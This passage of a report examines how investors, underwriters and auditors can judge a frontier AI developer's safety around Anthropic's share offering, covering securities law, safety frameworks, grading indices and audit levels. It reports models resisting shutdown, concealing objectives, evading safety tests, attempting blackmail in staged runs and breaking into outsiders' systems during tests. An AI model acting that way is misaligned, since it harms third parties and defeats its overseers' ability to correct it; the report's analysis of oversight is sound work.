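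A lender whose notes Broadcom backstops can study Broadcom's accounts and largely ignore Anthropic. Broadcom then has more reason to investigate Anthropic, because it takes on the risk that a safety failure stops Anthropic from paying. Credit rating agencies, whose grades many bond buyers rely on, also concentrate on borrowers' ability to repay.

### What asset owners ask for

Some pension funds and sovereign funds have set out what they expect of companies that use AI. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, asked for accountable boards, transparent and explainable systems, and robust risk management. These expectations apply equally to a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants and to a developer whose model can find flaws in a web browser. Risk management could cover all six parts of frontier safety practice,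 but a fund would need its own specialists to decide what "robust" means for a test of biological weapons knowledge.

Other guidance concerns financiers' own use of AI. In 2022 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published an ethical framework for professionals who use AI to manage money. The framework does not cover how to judge a company that builds AI.

Shareholder votes show that many investors want more disclosure about AI, though not necessarily about catastrophic risk. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposed.

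Shareholder votes may have less influence at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. All the shares Anthropic and its existing holders sold to the public were worth about 5% of the company at the offer price. The threshold counts only some voting shares, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but few pension funds could realistically qualify, even as a group.

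Many asset owners also hold the stock without having chosen it. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its global standard indexes at the end of November, and that the analytics firm Intropic estimated index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. A fund that must match an index can't refuse to hold a careless developer's stock or credibly threaten to sell it, though it can talk to managers and vote.

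### What the law asks of underwriters

Underwriters have a legal reason to investigate. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, includes a materially false statement or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but an underwriter can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statements were true. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take with their own property. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held that underwriters had to make some attempt to verify what managers told them.

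An underwriter doesn't have to investigate any part of the filing that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited annual accounts. It needs only to show that it did not believe the statements in that part were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The filing must identify the expert and include the expert's written consent.

Underwriters don't have to investigate expert-certified statements as closely, but safety statements don't normally qualify for this lighter treatment because no expert customarily certifies them, as a petroleum engineer may certify an oil company's reserves. Anthropic's filing describes how the company analyses models before release, but a developer's account of its own process isn't an expert's opinion unless the filing presents it as one. In principle, then, underwriters should investigate such an account as they would any other important claim about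 the business. If a named expert did certify safety statements in future, underwriters would have less legal reason to understand them.

Section 11 is still a weak incentive to judge safety, because liability depends on whether the filing is accurate. If a company warns that its models may break into other people's computers, an underwriter that has checked the warning has done its duty on that point, however dangerous the models are. Section 11 also covers only registered offerings, so venture investors and buyers in a private placement cannot sue under it.

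An investor who sues over a falsehood in the filing and still holds the shares can recover at most the difference between the offer price and the shares' lower value when the lawsuit begins, and can't sue more than three years after the offering. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and they closed at $81.91 on 24 November. An investor suing at that value could have claimed at most $1.09 a share, or about $1.07 billion across all 980 million shares, and only if the filing had contained a material falsehood that contributed to the fall. By early December the price was well above $83, so an investor who still held the shares would have had nothing to claim.

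### How the banks worked on Anthropic's offering

The underwriters worked under unusual restrictions, according to people close to the deal cited in Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Anthropic told some of the 22 banks to put only four people on the offering, all of them senior. That left little room for a technical specialist, although one person said the banks found a way around the limit. Most of the banks had to read documents on a platform that recorded who had looked at which page and didn't allow them to save copies. They received an amended filing at about 2 a.m. in New York and had several hours to approve it.

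These complaints don't show that the investigation was poor. In a large offering the lead banks do most of the checking and the others rely on them, though the others may share the liability if the work falls short. But in those conditions the other banks would have struggled to judge Anthropic's safety practices for themselves. The lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, declined to comment.

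Anthropic also asked some senior bankers not to work with rivals, including OpenAI, for six months after the listing. The restriction protects secrets, but a banker who had learned to assess Anthropic's safety evidence could not soon apply that skill to a rival's. Financiers have to compare developers to reward the safer ones.

### What investors asked before they bought

Anthropic's roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company pitches its shares to large investors, began on 10 November. According to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), shortly beforehand potential investors were pressing for a lower valuation and waiting for October's revenue, which the company had left blank in its filing. After a sharp fall in technology shares, they also doubted that the offering could go ahead on time.

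Vinn, Wang and Hu, in the Reuters article *Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead*, report that the two main questions at the roadshow were whether Anthropic could stay ahead as Google and others caught up, and whether Claude could succeed with office workers as it had with programmers. One investor said the company had not answered some questions in detail. Another described a meeting where investors could not dial in to ask questions and bankers largely read from prepared remarks. None of the people quoted mentioned a question about safety. Reuters spoke to only a handful of people, though, and an investor worried about safety might have raised it in a private meeting.

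*Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, in The Standard, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the subject himself at a JPMorgan event, telling investors that the company was "very paranoid" about safety. He said this had steered Anthropic towards business customers and coding tools, so he was presenting safety partly as a reason to expect good sales. Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) report in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* that Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager in the audience, said afterwards that he was impressed and that Amodei seemed "very thoughtful". Ackman may be right about him, but a chief executive's manner is weak evidence of whether the company's monitors work.

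Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that investors ask who can pause a release, whether the company can fund a delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. An investor could ask these questions without any knowledge of machine learning. Sharma also proposes that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before a launch.

Public figures allow a rough version of that exercise. Anthropic has about $71 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, or roughly $17.5 billion per 90 days. It expected to raise about $104.8 billion after costs from the public offering and the private placement, so it could meet those commitments through a 90-day delay even with no sales. The money raised has therefore made a pause easier to afford.

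The question of authority is harder. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive, Amodei, and a designated officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk other developers already create. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in new systems and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But a pause might require overruling his commercial judgement, so an investor could reasonably ask what would happen if he changed his mind.

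### What the demand for the shares can tell us

Investors had ordered twice the shares on offer by the end of the roadshow's first day and six times by the end of the third, according to Vinn and colleagues. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026) put orders near seven times supply on 16 November. Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and priced the shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78.

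The order book doesn't show whether investors examined Anthropic's safety practices and approved of them, or didn't care about them. An investor who spent a month on the company's risk reports and was satisfied places the same kind of order as one who never opened them. Investors in a popular offering also tend to ask for more shares than they want, because they expect to receive only part of their order. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of those investors could have done any due diligence beyond reading the prospectus.

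An order for shares also doesn't mean the buyer thinks the company is safe. The day before trading began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless, partly because of AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. An investor could agree with the statement and still buy, expecting the shares to rise long before any catastrophe.

Decisions not to invest would be more informative, but most go unrecorded. Vinn and colleagues found one investor who investigated the offering and did not invest. That investor's forecast for 2028 revenue was about 30% below the banks' estimate, so doubts about growth were at least part of the reason.

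The share price is no better a guide to Anthropic's safety practices. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and at $81.91 on 24 November, after a wider fall in technology stocks. By early December they were at about $121, according to MarketBeat's *Yorkville Ives Initiates Coverage on Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT)*. Better safety practices could not plausibly account for that rise of nearly 50% from the 24 November close.

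One event in this period did concern safety directly. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Coverage Initiated by Analysts at CLSA* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next major model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. MarketBeat classed the delay as negative news, which fits an analyst's ordinary view that a later product means later revenue. The shares were up 4.4% that day, but other news was also moving the price, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

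### The first analysts' notes

Analysts at several brokers and research firms published their first opinions within days of the listing. The table draws on Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, TVN24's *Ryzyka są wyjątkowo duże". Akcje Anthropic w dół* (a Polish report based on CNBC's coverage), and The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

| Analyst | Target or estimated value per share | Reported reasons and risks |
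|---|---|---|
| Melius | $155 within two years | Customers will use Claude more as the cost of each task falls |
| Needham | $150 | Anthropic belongs with Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Oppenheimer | $150 | Growing share of business spending on AI; risks from competition and computing commitments |
| Canaccord Genuity | $135 | Very fast growth; unusually large risks from infrastructure commitments and competition |
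| Citizens | $125 | Claude's part in building its own successor |
| Morningstar | $92 | Uncertainty over growth, costs and competition |
| Aswath Damodaran, New York University | $76 | Higher data centre costs and regulatory pressure |

News reports quote only a few lines from each note, so the full notes may say more about safety. Regulatory pressure, which Damodaran cites, is the reported reason most closely related to safety, because governments may tighten the rules after a safety failure. It also counts against the shares, and his valuation is the only one in the table that is lower than the offer price.

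The Citizens note shows how an analyst and a safety specialist can read the same fact in opposite ways. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and Citizens gave Claude's role in building its successor as a reason to buy. Anthropic's safety framework treats a dramatic speed-up of its research by AI as a dangerous threshold, and the critics who called the company reckless were worried about the same development. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, similarly sees an advantage in the models Anthropic keeps in-house, because rivals get fewer chances to learn from them. Neither reading is mistaken, since automated research could make Anthropic both very profitable and very dangerous, but a price target reflects only the profit.

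### Investors who could judge for themselves

Some investors do care about safety or can assess it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The May 2026 round raised more than 500 times as much, so an early backer's views now count for much less. Stakes also change hands. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder also professed concern about AI risk, invested in Anthropic in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 to repay creditors and had no reason to ask buyers about safety.

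The technology companies that invest in Anthropic are the strongest counterexample to the idea that financiers lack expertise. Ali's *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (2026) reports that seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* names Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon among the investors. Google trains frontier models itself, so its engineers could read an Anthropic system card and know which results were surprising.

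However, the information gap may be wider than usual because some of these investors are rivals. For competitive reasons, Anthropic withholds some of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and Google is among the last companies it would want to see them. The engineers who could interpret the evidence also may not be the people who approve the investment.

These companies also have commercial reasons to overlook a problem. Rolfes describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, since both sell access to Claude. Chip and cloud companies earn more when Anthropic trains more models, so a long pause for safety would reduce their sales, though it would protect their investment. Other investors might suspect that a warning from Google about carelessness at Anthropic was a competitor's tactic, and if Google said nothing, they couldn't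 tell whether it had found no problem or preferred to protect its sales. The shares in the private placement carry no votes, so the buyers gained no new say in how Anthropic is run.

A supplier can have more power over a developer through its contract than through its shares. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, and Rolfes estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Few lenders could make such an immediate threat. But if SpaceX ended the contract and cited safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had discovered a danger or wanted to hurt a competitor.

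## How far company safety reports can be relied on

Most financiers have neither Google's engineers nor a supplier's power to cut off computing, so most of what they know about a developer's safety comes from the developer. Developers' own accounts of their safety, or self-reports, are mainly system cards, risk reports, safety frameworks and prospectuses. Each comes under different rules, and a false claim that has few consequences in one could lead to an expensive lawsuit in another.

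### Who writes the reports and who checks them

| Self-report | Who writes it | What it must contain | Who checks it | What can follow if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Research and policy staff | In California, a summary of how the developer assessed catastrophic risks | Colleagues, and any evaluators the developer invites | A correction, or a fine for a materially false claim |
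| Risk report | Research and policy staff | Whatever the developer's own policy requires | Internal reviewers, sometimes outsiders | A correction, or a fine for a materially false claim |
| Safety framework | Policy staff and executives | In California, a description of thresholds, safeguards, security and governance | No official before publication | A fine for a false claim, or for breaking the framework |
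| Prospectus | Lawyers, executives and banks | The items on the regulator's form, and anything needed to keep them from misleading | The regulator's staff, underwriters and, for the accounts, auditors | Investor lawsuits, regulatory action, and prosecution for deliberate fraud |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Publishing a card used to be voluntary for American developers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not set minimum testing requirements.

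Risk reports also cover models that only the developer's staff use. Anthropic's policy commits it to a report every three to six months. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential, so lenders can't read them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but barely specifies how strict its policies must be, so a developer that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it would comply.

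The prospectus gets the most scrutiny from outsiders, but little of that scrutiny is technical. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales, has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff do comment on drafts. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compares Anthropic's seven drafts and infers from the edits what the staff objected to. For example, a claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption" of any technology disappeared, and one of the revenue measures gained a list of caveats. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, which uses a similar method, notes that not every edit comes from an SEC comment. Both articles mainly describe changes to passages about revenue, customers, contracts and voting control, and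 neither mentions a question about whether Anthropic's monitors work.

### What the graders found

Several groups have graded developers on what they publish, and a financier might hope to use the grades instead of reading the documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

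They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get by copying the best practice anyone had adopted on each criterion. For example, if two developers each scored 80% on a different one of two equally weighted criteria and 0% on the other, each would get 40% overall, but the peer ceiling would be 80%. The peer ceiling for the twelve real frameworks was 54%.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
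|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 39% | 17% |

The ceiling is so low because on some criteria no developer has a good practice for others to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. On the danger of losing control of a model, they typically described research they hoped to do.

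Governance is the area where developers could score highest, probably because they can borrow practices from older industries, but most haven't done so. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A bank can notice these gaps without machine learning specialists because it employs risk officers and internal auditors itself.

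Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and that companies may not do what they have written down. A developer could therefore raise its score by publishing a better policy and changing nothing else. Anthropic's 34% score is also for a version of its framework that it replaced about two months later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to grade how well sixteen companies had kept eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The promises covered matters such as outside testing and security, and each had its own rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero could reflect either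 poor security or good security that the company hasn't publicly described.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, covers a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, C+, and none of the eight companies scored above a D on preparing for existential risk. The grades combine evidence with the panel's opinion of what a responsible company should do, so an investor who thinks extinction is very unlikely could accept every fact in the index and still reject the grades.

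The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team of mostly university researchers, counts how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses, including its training data, computing and risk testing. In the 2025 edition the average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also made the criteria harder. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM does not train frontier models, so its lead is little help in judging which company is best at containing dangerous models.

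All these graders rely heavily on what developers disclose, so they can reward a company for publishing more but can rarely detect its mistakes. The break-in that Anthropic missed until August happened the month after Stelling and colleagues ranked the company first, and a grade based on published documents could not have reflected it. Very low grades are probably more useful to a financier than high ones, because a developer that hasn't written down who can stop a release may not have decided who can.

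### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

The risk section of Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October 2026 ran to about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An earlier confidential draft had about 80 pages on risk, against 38 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The longer section doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous or more careful than SpaceX. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling risk sections are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

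Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models could resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". In the draft, it also told investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work.

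Some capabilities might appear only after a model's release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic also doubted that insurers could cover a catastrophe. For a lender, a borrower whose main product might have to come off the market, and whose worst losses may be uninsurable, is a worse credit risk than its revenue alone would suggest.

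Other passages covered the commercial cost of caution. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new base model to protect its model weights from theft, and that it warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* adds that Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos because of its cyber abilities, and might have given up near-term revenue as a result. In the draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments uncertain and did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. It had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

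The prospectus also described break-ins by four models during tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. While trying to complete an impossible task, one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outsider's system and reached someone's personal data. Anthropic had already reported four break-ins, so probably only the details were new, although Hindustan Times calls the incidents previously undisclosed.

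### Candour or understatement

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. On that reading, buyers had the central fact and could decide for themselves. The State of AI adds that for years Anthropic's warnings did it little harm and helped its brand, whereas management is legally liable for the risk factors it states in a prospectus.

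Liability makes the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus more trustworthy in one respect, since the company has a strong reason not to invent facts. But it also gives the company reason to warn about everything, because an investor who loses money can sue over a danger the prospectus left out and has a much weaker case over one it described. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a similar admission in a system card, which gives the company less legal protection.

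In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger from AI, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He also thinks Anthropic understates how much it would give up for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

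A passage in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* supports his point about grammar, because it attributes the concern about catastrophic risk to people within the organisation and to other researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants. An investor reading it learns that some people are worried, but not whether the chief executive is. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and one of Anthropic's safety researchers has estimated more than 10% within a decade. The warnings journalists quoted from the prospectus include no probabilities.

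Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of the document. The statements about insurance, delays, concealment and weakening tests are specific and cover matters that could affect the value of investors' shares. The statement about extinction is more alarming but less informative, because an investor can't tell from it whether the risk is one in four or one in a million.

Chakravorti (2026) raises a further objection in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He says Anthropic describes the risks to shareholders with unusual zeal, but mentions harm to everyone else only as a possible cost to the company. He proposes a separate public risk statement. This is not a defect in a prospectus, which is meant to inform buyers of shares, but a pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would need to look elsewhere for most of the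 information it wants.

### The pledge to pause

Unlike a prospectus, which describes a company on a given date, a safety framework is a promise about what the company will do later. It is only as reliable as the company's willingness to keep it unchanged. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. In that version, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time.

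Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic said that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that its thresholds were less clear than it had hoped, because tests could fail to show whether a model had crossed one. It added that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, especially against theft by governments.

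Critics thought the company had removed the part of the policy that mattered most. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing and limiting risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed triggers, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

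Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit, and it is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep. But rivals were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and presumably gained some trust from it. The revision also made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Investors could previously ask whether training had continued without the required safeguards, but the answer now also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead.

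Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. Amodei's September essay had called for pacing the frontier, but as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will do little of this on its own. It will accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, but will wait for the whole industry before doing the rest. Anthropic did delay pretraining after it had dropped the pledge, but a lender can't rely on a developer to pause again without a commitment.

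Other developers besides Anthropic have loosened their policies. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments across the industry had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless the company kept a log of changes. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

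### What a false statement can cost

California's SB 53 doesn't necessarily cover every document that a developer calls a safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and it also has a better-known voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The legal duty to comply applies most clearly to the compliance framework, so breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might not violate the law.

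The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can seek the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. At its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lender might worry about a finding that a developer had lied about safety, but would not worry about fines of this size.

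Securities law puts far more money at stake. The hypothetical claim over the fall in Anthropic's shares by 24 November would have been worth up to about $1.07 billion, roughly a thousand times the largest California fine. Once a company is listed, investors can also sue under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule over statements outside the prospectus, including system cards. For these claims, they must prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the statement was important to investors, and that it caused their loss.

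Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency has already acted against companies that could not support their claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. For a first offence the FTC can usually obtain only an order and sometimes refunds, but a company that breaks the order faces fines.

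These laws help only if someone outside the company learns that a statement was false, and the most likely source is an employee. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on severe risks when they report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The SEC pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. But employees can report only what they know about, and for months nobody at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins.

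### Whether vague wording escapes the law

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this. It said the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came together with an ability to work autonomously for long periods.

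Vague wording protects a developer most when the developer is describing its future actions. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer that has only promised to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Courts also usually dismiss investors' claims over a company's general boasts, such as that it takes safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on such boasts.

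Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. A developer that told investors it believed the risk was "very low", without saying that this belief rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, would be open to a similar complaint. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports, which therefore gives it some legal protection.

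Company disclosures can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook warned investors that people might misuse its users' data when, according to the investors, it already knew that this had happened. A federal appeals court allowed their claim to proceed in 2023. Reports differ on whether Anthropic's prospectus describes shutdown resistance and behaviour resembling blackmail as observed or only possible. NDTV Profit presents them as seen in Anthropic's tests, while IBTimes UK says the warning concerned future systems. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had already reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one staged scenario. A complaint that the prospectus hid the behaviour would probably fail because the card was public, but a developer that had kept such results private would be in a weaker position.

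| Kind of statement | Example | How exposed the developer is |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary promise | It may pause development if appropriate | Hardly at all |
| General boast | It takes safety very seriously | Very little |
| Opinion | It believes the risk is very low | If it didn't believe this, or left out an important weakness in the basis |
| Possible event | Its models could resist shutdown | If this had already happened and investors didn't know |
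| Specific fact | Its clusters block all outbound traffic by default | If the statement is materially untrue |

A financier can use this ranking without judging whether any safeguard works. A lender could ask the developer to replace "may pause if appropriate" with the name of the person who decides and the test result that would trigger the decision, and write the new sentence into the loan contract. The developer might have a good technical reason to refuse, because nobody yet knows which test result should count. The lender would still have learned that the original sentence committed the developer to nothing.

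## What third-party evaluators and auditors add

A lender who doubts what a developer writes about itself can look for third-party assurance, which is a conclusion about the developer's safety claims from another organization. Companies and reporters use "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably for this, but the work may be a week of testing a single model or several months inside the company. What a financier can conclude depends on which was done.

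### From a single test to a certificate

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessment mostly as model testing. Outside groups run evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol was a test of this kind.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind such tests. These include that the testers have thought of every serious way the model could do harm, that the test task is a good stand-in for the harmful one, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well. A test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but only much weaker evidence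 that it lacks one.

Testing only the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that such tests won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It wants outsiders to examine training as well, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it learned from, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

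An outsider can also review a developer's own report by checking whether the evidence supports its conclusions. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. A review may be unfavorable. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote of the February 2026 report, which relied on a survey of 16 staff, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR objected to the survey's wording as well as its size, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions. Despite these criticisms, Anthropic could have truthfully told a lender that METR had reviewed the report.

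Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, can look for problems the developer hasn't noticed. But their conclusions cover only the parts of the company they had time and permission to examine.

An audit against a standard compares a company with requirements written beforehand. Auditors already do this for ordinary computer security, where SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification are routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of frontier developers, but point out that no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. An auditor can use the developer's own policy or the law instead, but a developer can pass an audit against an undemanding policy without being safe.

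A certificate reduces an audit to the statement that a company met a standard on a certain date. Financiers like certificates because they are easy to file, but that also makes them easy to treat as a formality.

| Assurance | What a financier may infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one model | The model can do at least what the testers got it to do | Other models, and abilities the testers failed to bring out |
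| Review of a company's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence the reviewer saw | Whether that evidence was complete and accurate |
| Embedded evaluation | How safety practices work in the areas the evaluators reached | Every other area |
| Audit against a standard | Whether the company met the stated requirements | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
| Certificate | A certifying body found the standard met on that date | Most of the detail, and anything that has changed since |

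### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two audits against the same standard can differ in how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
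| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy | $1 million or more |
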